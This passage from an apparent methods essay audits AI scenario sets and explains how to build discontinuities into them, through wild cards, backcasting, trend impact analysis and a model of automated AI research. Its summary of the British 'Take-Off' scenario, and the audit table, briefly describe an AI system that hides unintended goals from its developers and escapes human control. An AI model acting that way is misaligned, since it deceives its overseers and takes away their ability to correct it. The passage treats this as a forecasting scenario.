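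*Plateau* comes closest to a bifurcation scenario. In the web version of the scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, developers run short of good training data while a trade war and the threat of recession frighten investors. In early 2027, the leading company gambles on a training run with five times the compute used for any public model. In the ending *A bright winter*, the run brings only modest gains, AI shares plunge, and the surviving companies concentrate on cheap and useful products. In *Decentralised mayhem*, the run succeeds. Another company releases a comparable open-weight model, outsiders remove its safeguards, and criminals use it for a wave of cyberattacks.

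The two endings branch from a shared past at an identifiable point, as a bifurcation scenario requires. However, the second ending needs leaked secrets, an open release and failed safeguards as well as a successful training run. The economic downturn occurs in both endings, so a reader cannot tell how much depends on it.

Both slow scenarios in the British set include a market correction in 2028. In *Slow Burn*, many start-ups collapse and business investment shrinks. The market has mostly recovered by 2030, but the correction has a lasting effect on AI companies, which put more effort into selling existing models. *Take-Off* contains a much larger break, in which AI automates AI research and rapidly improves itself. By 2030, the leading system controls critical infrastructure and hides goals that its developers never intended.

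For other unlikely events, GO-Science suggests a separate exercise in which users ask how a shock would affect their policies or push the world towards a particular scenario. It divides shocks into policies that fail, trends that stop and events that nobody expected. Like the bifurcations in VISIONS, these shocks are separate from the stories and do not change them. The examples are also rather mild. In one, the big technology companies fall behind the frontier, and in another, countries unexpectedly agree on safety standards.

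Users can also remove breaks from a scenario set. When the British Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for its planning, it assumed advanced AI and kept only the three scenarios with higher capability. It extended these towards more extreme conditions, but dropping the two slow scenarios removed the market correction and the East Asian conflict, which occur only there.

### How people respond to AI

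A break can also come from how people react to a technology. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual AI catastrophe neglect such reactions. He criticizes two 2025 papers, one by Kasirzadeh and one by Kulveit and colleagues, rather than the three scenario sets. The two papers describe AI slowly weakening institutions or taking over human roles until society collapses or people permanently lose their influence. Jedlička objects that both papers extrapolate present trends and include only feedback that makes things worse, as though nobody would resist effectively.

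He describes several social mechanisms that could redirect the path:

- **Interpretation.** People act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true, just as a false rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank.
- **Mobilisation and countermobilisation.** Workers who lose their jobs may organise against AI, while people whose income depends on it organise in its defence.
- **Path dependence and lock-in.** Early choices become hard to reverse. Britain settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks by law in 1846, and large parts of the industry had to follow.
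- **Divergence between political systems.** The United States, China and the European Union have different institutions, so AI is likely to spread through them at different speeds.
- **Attachment and reactance.** Some people form bonds with AI companions, while others resist AI because they feel that it threatens their freedom.

Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a break in society that happens before AI reaches a technological threshold, because people expect it to. A forecast of superhuman AI could then prove false by frightening people into stopping AI development. It could also lead governments to speed up development, so the rule against an arms race without automated AI research is open to question.

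These mechanisms are plausible, but the historical evidence that resistance changes the course of a technology is mixed. Jedlička's examples include the English textile workers known as Luddites, who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also consider revolt, but they assume that security forces equipped with AI could suppress it.

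The disagreement is therefore partly about how much power people will keep as AI takes over more work. A strike pressures employers because they need the strikers. If AI could replace the strikers, a strike would achieve little, so resistance seems more likely to change the path if it comes early. Jedlička does not offer a systematic procedure for turning his mechanisms into scenarios, which makes them less useful to someone who has to write a set of scenarios.

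His criticism applies most clearly to the British scenarios. They include mass protests and political parties that campaign against AI, but GO-Science assumes throughout that neither regulation nor public backlash has prevented the developments it describes. It also leaves out any intervention by the British government so that officials can test their own policies. As a result, the scenarios cannot show AI provoking a response that stops it, a limitation similar to the one created by the IPCC's rule against new climate policies.

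The Centre for Future Generations covers public backlash better, even though it classed backlash as an upstream factor. In its scenario *Decentralised mayhem*, cyberattacks and public anger lead the United States, the European Union and China to ban the open publication of large models. Hobbs and colleagues mention public attitudes mainly as a possible cause of faster or slower progress.

### How serious the omissions are

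Sorting futures by speed is easy to defend. All three sets look only a few years ahead, and trend scenarios suit short periods better than long ones. Speed also affects almost every decision about AI, from school curricula to the electricity grid. Hobbs and colleagues wanted to give governments a baseline for AI capability, which did not require a full political history for each scenario.

Scenarios of slow AI progress can also include a discontinuity. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the compute used to train leading models has more than quadrupled every year since 2010, and larger models have performed better. If further increases stopped improving models, the relation between compute and capability would have changed, which would be a hidden discontinuity. Both the OECD stall and *Plateau* include this possibility, so neither set is mere extrapolation.

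The short period is a weaker defence for the fast scenarios, because if AI reaches human level on most abilities within five years, laws, alliances and financial markets could change just as much in that time. Yet the OECD and British sets link a fall in AI investment only with slower progress. A crash during rapid progress would raise different questions, such as who takes over the data centres of bankrupt companies and whether governments rescue the leading developers.

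The three teams were not independent, so their similar choices do not show that speed is the best way to divide possible futures. Hobbs and Docherty contributed to the Centre for Future Generations scenarios, and Hobbs was also an outside expert for the British set. The Centre's team took the earlier British exercise as confirmation that morphological analysis suited the subject.

The four audit questions give different results for the three sets:

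| Question | Hobbs and colleagues | GO-Science | Centre for Future Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does any variable change direction? | No. Capability rises or levels off in every scenario. | Yes. Company valuations fall in 2028 in *Open Frontier*, and investment falls in *Slow Burn*. | Yes. In *A bright winter*, investment collapses and later begins to recover. |
| Does any causal relation change? | Possibly. In the stall, extra compute may no longer improve AI, but this is only one suggested cause. | Yes. In *Take-Off*, AI drives its own development and escapes human control. | Yes. Larger training runs stop paying off in *A bright winter*, and AI automates its own development in *Take-off*. |
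| Does any scenario begin with an event? | No. Events are only possible reasons for a given speed. | No, but a market correction and a conflict interrupt the slow scenarios. | Not at the outset, but events such as a failed training run or an invasion shape several endings. |
| Would a single growth rate for each scenario reproduce the set? | Nearly. Simple rules for the doubling time produce all four software curves. | No. Scenarios with equal capability differ in jobs, security and politics. | No. Compute follows a slowing trend, but events alter it in six of the ten endings. |

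## How to build a peripheral case

Most groups that write scenarios use some version of intuitive logics, the method associated with Shell. In *The current state of scenario development*, Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007) found 23 variations of scenario technique and regretted that intuitive logics had become so dominant that most practitioners did not know of the others. The method can produce a peripheral scenario but does not require one. A writer who wants one can reword a single stage of the method, or start instead from a list of unlikely events, an extreme outcome, or a baseline that an event then disrupts.

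### Where the standard method loses extremes

*Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) divides intuitive logics into eight stages. The example in the right-hand column is invented.

| Stage | What the group does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agrees on a focal issue | How much compute will AI developers have for training in five years? |
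| 2 | Lists the driving forces behind it | Factory capacity, export rules, interest rates, electricity prices |
| 3 | Links the forces by cause and effect into clusters, each leading to one outcome | Factory capacity and export rules determine the supply of chips |
| 4 | Describes the two most extreme yet still plausible outcomes of each cluster | The supply of chips grows very fast or quite slowly |
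| 5 | Ranks the clusters by impact and uncertainty and keeps the top two | Chip supply and investment |
| 6 | Combines the outcomes of these two clusters in a 2×2 matrix | Plenty of chips but little money, and three other combinations |
| 7 | Adds details to each of the four combinations | Chips become cheap and small developers buy them |
| 8 | Writes a story explaining how each combination comes about | A path from today's shortage to a glut |

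Stage 4 limits how extreme an outcome can be, because the group must still find it plausible. Stage 5 can then remove an unlikely event altogether, however large its impact would be, because people often feel sure it won't happen and give it a low score for uncertainty. For example, a group that assumes its chip supply is secure would keep investment and electricity prices as its key uncertainties and never write a scenario about a chip shortage.

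The matrix also does not show the path to each outcome. It combines end states, and the group can write a smooth story leading to each of them. Bishop and colleagues add that it is very hard to capture the uncertainties of the future in only two dimensions.

### An experiment on the word "plausible"

Supporters of intuitive logics ask for plausible outcomes because they expect a question about probability to make people rely on past experience. Derbyshire and colleagues tested whether the choice of word has this effect. In September 2021, they recruited 264 native English speakers with university degrees through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. After a short training exercise, each person considered two topics, coronavirus deaths in England and the median house price in the United Kingdom.

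For each topic, participants saw a diagram of the driving forces, followed by one version that led to a high outcome and another that led to a low one. They also saw the August 2021 figure, which was 2,989 deaths in the month or a house price of £264,244. They then gave a high and a low value for deaths in February 2022 and for house prices in August 2022. Depending on their group, participants were told to give "surprising", "plausible" or "probable" values. Everyone saw a simple diagram for one topic and a complex one for the other.

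The main measure was the range between each person's high and low values. For house prices, the range averaged roughly £193,000 in the "surprising" group, £91,000 in the "plausible" group and £76,000 in the "probable" group. Each effect size in the table is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of answers within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

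| Groups compared | Coronavirus deaths | House prices |
|---|---|---|
| Surprising and plausible | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Surprising and probable | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Plausible and probable | 0.19, not statistically significant | 0.27 |

The house-price result is much stronger than the coronavirus result. For coronavirus, the "surprising" group's average range was about 40,000 deaths with the simple diagram, but the standard deviation was three times as large, so a few enormous answers must have pulled the average up. With the complex diagram, the "surprising" range was slightly narrower than the "plausible" one, at 10,120 deaths against 10,739. The significance tests were also one-sided, so they could detect a difference only in the predicted direction. Under a two-sided test, the coronavirus difference between "surprising" and "plausible" and the small house-price difference between "plausible" and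 "probable" would both narrowly miss the usual 5 percent threshold.

The closing questionnaire in Derbyshire and colleagues' study only partly supports their conclusion that people understand "plausible" and "probable" in much the same way. Participants rated eleven statements about the word in their instructions, such as "likely to happen" and "follows from an understandable and compelling story". The statements about plausibility and probability formed a single factor in the "surprising" group but separate factors in the other two groups. Many people can apparently tell the two words apart, but the distinction had little effect on the numbers they gave.

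The complexity of the diagram had no significant effect on the ranges, so a group cannot rely on a more detailed cluster to produce more extreme outcomes.

Wider ranges are not necessarily more accurate, and Derbyshire and colleagues did not score the answers against what happened. Someone who predicts between zero and a million deaths will almost certainly be right, but a hospital could not use that forecast to plan. The participants also worked alone for about 20 minutes, and Prolific had not selected them for expertise. A real scenario exercise can bring a group together for several days, and the members might persuade one another to give less extreme answers.

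Steady growth can produce an extreme number without any break in the trend. Asking for "surprising" values in stage 4 is still an easy way to get more extreme outcomes, provided the writer then looks for an event that could cause them.

In the mid-twentieth century, the economist George Shackle built a theory of decisions based on surprise. In *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, Derbyshire (2017) explains that Shackle's decision-maker rates each outcome from zero, if it seems perfectly possible, to a maximum, if it seems impossible. Probabilities must add up to 100 percent, so adding an outcome means lowering the probability of others. Surprise ratings have no fixed total, which makes it easier to add possibilities late in a discussion. Derbyshire used the theory to defend judging scenarios by plausibility rather than probability, so the later experiment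 weakens part of his own earlier argument.

### Listing and screening wild cards

Writers can also begin with the event. *Wildcard scenarios*, a 2026 commentary in The Strategist, an Australian security publication, uses "wildcard" and "black swan" as synonyms, but someone drawing up a list needs to know which events anyone could have foreseen. Bengston (2023), in *Wild Cards in Natural Resource Planning*, sorts them by how easily people can detect them in advance:

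- **In plain sight.** Experts know that similar events have happened, or see warning signs, as they did before the coronavirus pandemic.
- **On the horizon.** Any signs are faint and buried among irrelevant ones, as before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.
- **Over the horizon.** Nobody could identify the event beforehand, whatever method they used.

Each kind of event needs a different search. Experts can name most events in plain sight. For those on the horizon, Bengston recommends methods that draw on imagination. For example, a committee of the Finnish parliament held a public writing competition about black swans and received 132 short stories. A European project searched science fiction for wild cards. No list can include events over the horizon.

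A writer can combine these searches in six steps:

1. List the conditions that the trend depends on, and ask what could end each of them. Growth in compute needs new chips, money, electricity and permission to build.
2. Ask experts which events they expect sooner or later but leave out of their plans.
3. Ask people outside the field the same question, and look through fiction and the history of similar trends.
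4. Keep the events that would change a main variable for good or force the reader to make a different decision, and drop any that an existing scenario already covers.
5. Trace the consequences of the remaining events. One common tool is the futures wheel, a diagram with the event at the centre, its direct effects around it and their effects further out.
6. Rewrite the story from the event onwards, so that the event changes what follows. The VISIONS project skipped this step when it presented its breaks beside its scenarios.

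Dropping events in step 4 because they are improbable would defeat the purpose of a peripheral case. Bengston repeats a story about Matthew Ridgway, later an American general, who wrote a war game in 1940 about a surprise attack on the fleet at Pearl Harbor. His fellow officers refused to play it because they thought the attack too improbable. People retell the story because the attack happened, and nobody counts the improbable war games that officers were right to skip. But a war game costs far less than a fleet, so the officers could have afforded to play many about attacks that never happened.

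Events that seem unlikely this year may be fairly likely over the period of a scenario. An event with a 2 percent chance of happening each year has about a 40 percent chance of happening at least once in 25 years. Bengston describes a study of European transport in which experts rated 14 wild cards on their likelihood in different periods, their impact and the importance of preparing for them. The experts thought several would become highly likely by 2040 or later. Bengston notes that the exercise took a lot of work from busy people and happened only once, so its ratings will go out of date.

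### Working back from an extreme outcome

People who write forwards from the present tend to carry its assumptions with them, so in backcasting the writer fixes a state of affairs at the end of the period and works back to its causes. Bishop and colleagues give an example from NASA, where John Anderson wanted engineers to suggest bolder research. He asked them to suppose that a spacecraft had completed a one-day mission to Jupiter, which no existing rocket could come close to achieving, and to say what technologies it must have used. He then asked what each technology would have required, and repeated the question until the engineers reached research they could start soon.

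A scenario writer can use the same approach to find the causes of a break:

1. Choose an extreme value for a main variable, perhaps one that somebody gave when asked for a "surprising" outcome.
2. Ask what must have been true shortly before, and write down every answer that would be enough to produce the outcome.
3. Repeat the question for each answer until the chain reaches conditions that exist today.
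4. Read the chain forwards and repair any step that would not lead to the next.
5. Mark the step at which the path leaves the trend. If there is no such step, the result is a trend scenario with an unusual ending.

Suppose that in five years the largest AI training run uses no more compute than today's largest. Developers might have lacked chips or money, or a treaty might have banned larger runs. If they lacked money, lenders might have withdrawn after a large default, or customers might have found that smaller models met their needs. Each of these chains of causes needs its own scenario, whereas the OECD's stall scenario grouped such causes in one story.

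A condition that appears in several chains deserves particular attention. According to Bishop and colleagues, IBM's version of the method is to start from several detailed futures and look for the scientific breakthroughs that one or more of them would need.

The weakness of backcasting is that writers can easily explain almost any outcome once they have accepted it. One check is to show the first half of the story to someone who doesn't know the ending and ask what could happen next. If the outcome still surprises them after they read the rest, the chain of events probably lacks a cause.

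### Trend impact analysis

Neither of these procedures gives a new curve for a variable such as compute. Trend impact analysis does. Ted Gordon developed it at The Futures Group, an American consulting firm, to combine a numerical forecast with judgements about possible events. *An enhanced approach for Trend Impact Analysis* explains the need for it: forecasts built only on historical data ignore events without precedent. Following the account by Bishop and colleagues, an analyst proceeds roughly like this:

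1. Extrapolate the trend to get a baseline without surprises.
2. Choose an event that could disturb it and estimate its probability.
3. Estimate how long after the event the trend first changes noticeably, how long it takes to reach its greatest distance from the baseline, and how long it takes for the effect to become constant.
4. Estimate the size of the effect at its greatest and once it is constant.
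5. Draw the new curve and compare it with the baseline.

If the constant effect is zero, the event was a passing shock. An analyst who estimates only the greatest effect cannot tell a passing shock from a lasting one.

*A Study on Trend Impact Analysis Based of Adaptive Neuro-Fuzzy Inference System* (Kim and Lee, 2023) proposes a way to estimate the event's probability over time for different degrees of severity. This helps because a mild disruption and a severe one may have very different probabilities. But someone still has to judge the size of the effect, and readers may mistake that guess for a measurement because the new curve looks neat.

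### A worked example: chips from Taiwan

Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year, close to the rate Hobbs and colleagues reported for the years since 2010. After one year, a crisis around Taiwan disrupts the chip supply, and growth falls to 1.5-fold a year for two years. Compute still grows because developers keep the chips they have and use more of them for training. Growth then returns to fourfold a year. These figures are illustrative assumptions, and real limits on compute need separate evidence.

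| Years from now | Baseline compute | Compute with disruption | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 2 | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| 3 | 64 | 9 | 14% |
| 4 | 256 | 36 | 14% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 144 | 14% |

The effect is greatest after three years and stays constant from then on, at 86 percent below the baseline. The loss looks enormous, but at fourfold growth developers would make it up fairly soon. The delay, meaning how much earlier the baseline reached the same level, is

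delay = *d* × (1 − ln *g* / ln *G*)

where *d* is the length of the disruption in years, *g* is the yearly growth factor during it and *G* is the normal one. Here the delay is 2 × (1 − ln 1.5 / ln 4), or about 1.4 years. Each year of disruption brings only as much growth as three and a half months of the normal trend.

Suppose the disruption has a 15 percent chance. The expected delay is 0.15 × 1.4, or about 0.2 years (eleven weeks). Averaging the amounts of compute instead makes the disruption look even smaller. The expected amount after five years is 0.85 × 1,024 + 0.15 × 144, or about 892, which is only five weeks behind the baseline.

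In the example, there is either no delay or one of about 17 months, so neither average describes a possible future. A company that plans to repay a loan from sales of its next model might easily survive an 11-week delay but go bankrupt during a 17-month one. The disrupted curve therefore has to remain a separate scenario, whether or not the writer assigns it a probability.

The result also depends on how growth recovers:

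| Growth after the disruption | Compute after 5 years | Delay after 5 years | Delay after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eightfold a year until it catches up | 576 | 0.4 years | none |
| Fourfold a year | 144 | 1.4 years | 1.4 years |
| Threefold a year | 81 | 1.8 years | 2.9 years |

In the top row, factories work through a backlog of orders and the shock passes. In the bottom row, the shock leaves a permanent change, such as governments forcing chipmakers to build smaller and more expensive factories at home. That makes the disruption the start of a discontinuity, even though the crisis lasts no longer than in the other rows. A writer who is unsure about the recovery should spend more time on the recovery than on the details of the crisis.

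Forecasters can also apply the same event to the other scenarios in a set. If compute had been growing only twofold a year, two years of 1.5-fold growth would delay it by about 0.8 years. This would fill a gap in the Centre for Future Generations scenarios, which include the loss of Taiwan's chips only during an arms race.

The calculation covers one variable, but a crisis around Taiwan might also cause a recession or draw the United States and China into a war. The scenario's story also has to cover those effects and how governments and investors would respond. Trend impact analysis also relies on the analyst being able to estimate the event's effect in advance, which is much harder when feedback or a threshold could magnify a small disturbance.

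### Choosing shocks and knowing when to stop

A shock that fades before the end of the period usually adds little to a set of long-term scenarios. If compute catches up within six years, a scenario for the tenth year will look the same with or without the crisis. The writer can still keep the shock if, while it lasts, it forces an irreversible decision such as closing a factory or going to war. Otherwise it belongs in a short-term contingency plan.

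Writers are also tempted to choose shocks for their drama. *Wild Cards* (2001), adapted from a book by the futurist John Petersen, requires a wild card to be global, fast-moving and beyond the control of any single institution, group or individual. Used to screen shocks, this definition would exclude a slow change and arguably an invasion that one government could order or call off. In a 2006 article in the Journal of Futures Studies, Elina Hiltunen found that many published examples of wild cards were gradual changes. Such changes may still matter, but a writer who gives them a sudden beginning will describe the wrong process and look for the wrong warning signs.

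One way to test whether a dramatic event belongs in a scenario is to replace it with a duller one. If an earthquake or an export ban would disrupt the chip supply in the same way as an invasion and leave the rest of the story unchanged, the invasion adds only excitement. If the story depends on the war and its effects on alliances, the invasion should stay.

Lists of wild cards can also grow without end. When Bengston and two colleagues used a futures wheel to explore abrupt climate change, they found more than 200 consequences, some of which were wild cards themselves. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) offers a model for stopping in its account of the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions in several rounds and see an anonymous summary of the answers between them. The organisers decide beforehand to stop after a certain number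 of rounds, when the experts agree or when the answers become stable. Agreement is a poor reason to stop looking for wild cards, since the one person who disagrees may have noticed something the others missed. The other two criteria can be adapted into a simple rule:

1. Before starting, set a maximum number of rounds, such as five, and bring new people into each round.
2. Group the events by their effects: which causal relation they break, how far they move the main variables and whether those variables recover.
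3. Stop when two rounds in a row have added no new group, or when the maximum is reached.
4. Develop one event from each group, choosing the one whose consequences are easiest to trace.

An earthquake and an export ban might form one group, while a discovery that made training ten times cheaper would start another. The numbers in the rule are judgement calls, and a team with more time could allow more rounds. Grouping by effect also gives some protection against events that nobody listed, because an unforeseen event may still have a listed effect, such as interrupting the supply of chips for two years. For events whose effects nobody imagined, Bengston recommends general resilience, which includes keeping a variety of options and linking the parts of a system loosely enough that one can fail without bringing down the rest.

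## How to build a bifurcation case

A small change can put a system on a different path if the system's feedback amplifies it. A list of dramatic events won't reveal this kind of break, because the immediate cause may look trivial. To build a bifurcation case, the writer has to find the feedback and work out which condition determines whether it amplifies the change.

### How a small change has a large effect

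A short equation shows the idea:

d*x*/d*t* = *a* + *x* − *x*³

The variable *x* describes the state of a system, *t* is time and *a* is an outside condition that changes slowly. The left-hand side is the speed at which *x* changes, so the system is at rest wherever the right-hand side equals zero. In a shallow lake, for example, *x* could stand for the water's murkiness and *a* for the inflow of fertiliser, each measured from a midpoint of zero. The term *x* is the feedback. Murky water shades out the plants that keep a lake clear, so it becomes murkier. The term −*x*³ opposes this feedback and outweighs it when *x* is far from zero.

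If *a* is zero, the lake can rest at −1 (clear), 0 or 1 (murky). The clear and murky states are stable, so the lake returns to them after a small disturbance. The middle state is unstable, so a lake that starts at 0.01 ends up murky and one that starts at −0.01 ends up clear.

Suppose the inflow slowly rises while the lake is clear. The clear state shifts from −1 to −0.79 when *a* reaches 0.3, and to −0.63 at 0.38. The watershed moves towards it from the other side, and at about 0.385 (exactly 2/(3√3)) the two meet and vanish. At 0.39, the only resting state left is 1.16, so the lake turns murky. The rise from 0.38 to 0.39 moves the resting state almost five times as far as the rise from 0 to 0.38 did.

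Reversing that last step does not clear the water, because at 0.38 the murky state is still stable. The inflow has to fall below −0.385 before the murky state vanishes. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis. Many bifurcations lack it, so a writer needs a separate reason to claim that a change is hard to undo.

### What the loose meaning loses

The term "bifurcation" is useful when it marks a point where a measurable quantity decides which branch occurs and a small change in the situation could change the result. Scenario writers often use it for any fork in a story, as the VISIONS team did, and *Global Discontinuity* lists it as a related term beside wild cards and black swans. Suppose a set of scenarios branches on whether a parliament bans large AI training runs. The two branches may lead to very different worlds, but the story doesn't identify a quantity that decides the vote,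 so nobody can measure how close the ban is. It also gives no reason to think that a slightly different situation would have changed the result.

The writer could turn this fork into a bifurcation by adding a mechanism. If politicians join a campaign only when it already looks popular, support that passes a certain level will keep growing, while support that falls just short of it will shrink. Readers could then track the number of supporters and ask what would raise it above that level.

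### Four steps

1. Find a feedback loop. Start with a main variable and trace its effects until the chain returns to it. If the chain never returns, the material suits a peripheral case better.
2. Find the quantity that decides whether the loop amplifies a change or lets it die out. Often this is the share of a change that comes back after one trip around the loop. Above 1, the change grows with every trip, and below 1 it fades.
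3. Write one path on each side of the threshold. Give both paths the same starting point and the same outside events, and let only the deciding quantity differ. On the amplifying path, explain what eventually stops the growth.
4. Name what people could observe near the threshold, how often they could measure it and how large the error would be.

For the second step, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a useful rule that the strength of a loop is the product of the strengths of its links. Each link's strength is measured as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 percent change in an input. One weak link can therefore keep a whole loop below the threshold.

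The third step is easy to get wrong. For example, the two endings of *Plateau* differ in more than the result of the training run.

### Automated AI research

AI already does part of the research that improves AI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) examines what would happen if AI did all of it on a fixed stock of chips. The paper's toy model starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the researcher's efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run two copies.

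If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months, and progress slows. If it takes three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress speeds up. The pace stays the same if a doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

A general version uses *S* for the level of software, meaning how much research the same chips can do:

d*S*/d*t* = *kS*^(1+*d*)

The constant *k* sets the starting pace, and *d* determines how the growth rate changes as *S* grows. Dividing both sides by *S* gives a growth rate of *kS*^*d*, which rises with *S* if *d* is positive and falls if *d* is negative. Each doubling takes 2^(−*d*) times as long as the last.

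| | *d* = 0.2 | *d* = 0 | *d* = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 5.2 months | 6 months | 6.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 21 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 35 months | 60 months | 121 months |
| Software after one year (start = 1) | 4.5 | 4 | 3.7 |
| Software after three years (start = 1) | 1,800 | 64 | 24 |

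When *d* is 0.2, the equation fits infinitely many doublings into a finite time, as in the OECD's fastest scenario. Here that time is 6 ÷ (1 − 2^(−0.2)), or about 46 months, so the equation must stop holding before then. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect frictions to turn such growth into an S-shaped curve, though they do not know when.

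This threshold differs from the lake's. Software has no resting state to jump from, and the paths separate gradually. If *d* later falls below zero, the acceleration ends, but developers keep the software they already have.

### What decides the sign of d

Better software supplies more research labour, which raises the pace of progress in proportion to *S*^*p*. But researchers also use up the easiest improvements, which lowers the pace in proportion to *S*^(−*β*). The net exponent is *d* = *p* − *β*.

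Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), use median values that correspond to *p* = 0.3 and *β* = 0.25. Doubling the research labour then raises the pace by only about 23 percent, partly because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts and partly because research also needs chips for experiments. These values give *d* = 0.05. If a fixed human staff did all the research, better software would add no labour and *d* would be −0.25, so automation could move *d* from negative to positive.

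Most empirical work estimates the ratio *p*/*β*, known as the returns to research or *r*. It measures how many times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. An *r* above 1 means that *d* is positive, but the size of *d* also depends on *p*:

*d* = *p* × (1 − 1/*r*)

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) collected published estimates and added his own. Several of the published estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that gathers data on AI development. The last two columns below show the formula's results.

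| Estimate | Central *r* | Range | *d* if *p* = 1 | *d* if *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs (Epoch AI) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | −0.20 | −0.06 |
| Image recognition (Epoch AI) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Language models (Epoch AI) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Overall judgement (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Cost of running models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

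Only the range for language models is entirely above 1. The values of 0.2 and −0.2 in the earlier table match image recognition and chess, but only if *p* is 1, that is, if doubling the labour doubles the pace. Ten doublings take about 52 months with *d* at 0.05 and about 70 months with *d* at −0.05. A scenario for the next three years would then hardly show the difference unless progress started much faster.

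Davidson and Houlden do expect a faster start. Their median guess is that full automation would immediately make software progress eight times as fast. Such a jump raises *k* and does not depend on the sign of *d*. In Eth and Davidson's example, *r* is 0.7 and each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last. If the first doubling takes one month, software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year.

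Davidson and Houlden reached their median of 1.2 by adjusting an older estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. They doubled it because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and raised it again for improvements made after the main training run. Then they lowered it because compute would no longer grow and because returns tend to worsen over time. For the first adjustment, small machine-learning experiments had suggested a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity had suggested 2.5. If they had used 1.7 instead of 2 and kept the other adjustments the same, the median would be about 1.0, roughly at the threshold.

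### Objections to the research loop

The most common objection is that new ideas need testing, so a fixed stock of chips might limit progress however many AI researchers there are. Whether it does depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace compute in research. If the elasticity is below 1, fixed compute caps the useful research effort, whereas above 1 extra labour can make up for missing compute indefinitely.

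Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor with 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had used far more of it per employee, which gave an elasticity of 2.58. But the largest models had grown, so an experiment near that scale needed more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw compute, the estimate fell to about zero.

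The data are too weak to decide between these results. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. The gap is very large, although the definitions may differ.

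Software progress could also speed up a lot before reaching a ceiling. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Davidson examines a standard formula in which labour replaces compute only moderately well. It implies that software progress could become at most about 30 times faster, however many AI researchers were added and however capable they were.

Tadepalli raises a different difficulty, that many copies of a weak researcher may never do the work of a strong one. He therefore sets two conditions: AI has to become cheaper to run on the tasks it can already do, and it has to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. Both conditions held in 49 percent of his simulations. He warns against reading this as a probability, because he chose the inputs to span the published evidence. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, so he cannot use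 it to answer the main objection.

The loop might amplify only for a while. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up some parts of model development but not others. If two necessary processes each use half of the compute, cutting one's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency, and further progress then depends on the other.

Training time also limits how fast gains can compound. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates a reproduction number for AI research, like that of an epidemic. If it is 1.2 and a new model takes six months to develop, a small gain can grow by at most 20 percent every six months, however fast the research goes. Developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training, and Davidson and Houlden found that including this trade-off barely changed their results.

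These objections lower the likely value of *d* or shorten the time it stays positive, but none of them establishes its sign. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, 2025) concludes that the existing data and models are too weak to do so and that researchers need targeted experiments. Until someone runs them, a long-term scenario set needs a path in which *d* is positive and another in which it is negative.

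### Writing and observing the two paths

Both research paths can begin when a developer automates nearly all of its research. In the first year, software improves quickly on both, and outsiders cannot tell them apart. On the amplifying path, each new model then arrives sooner than the last, staff have less time to test it, and a lead of a few months becomes hard for rivals to close. Growth slows when software approaches its limits or the developer runs short of compute for experiments.

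On the other path, the first burst uses up the easy improvements. Each doubling takes longer, rivals catch up, and developers go back to competing for chips. The writer should avoid adding a war or a new law to only one path, because readers then couldn't tell what made the paths differ.

The speed of progress is a poor guide to which side of the threshold a developer is on. Burtsev points out that a large staff and plenty of compute can produce rapid progress without amplification, and that a loop just above the threshold may grow too slowly for anyone to notice. Measuring successive doublings does not help much at first either. In the example, the second doubling takes 5.2 months on one path and 6.9 on the other, but Epoch AI's estimate of the doubling time for language models, roughly 8 months, has a 95 percent range of 5 to 14.

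Measuring the links of the loop directly would be more useful. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop sustains itself if one extra point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate that the increase has been 9 percent since coding agents arrived, and it appears to be rising. They recommend that developers randomly assign different amounts of labour and compute to research teams, or at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of each.

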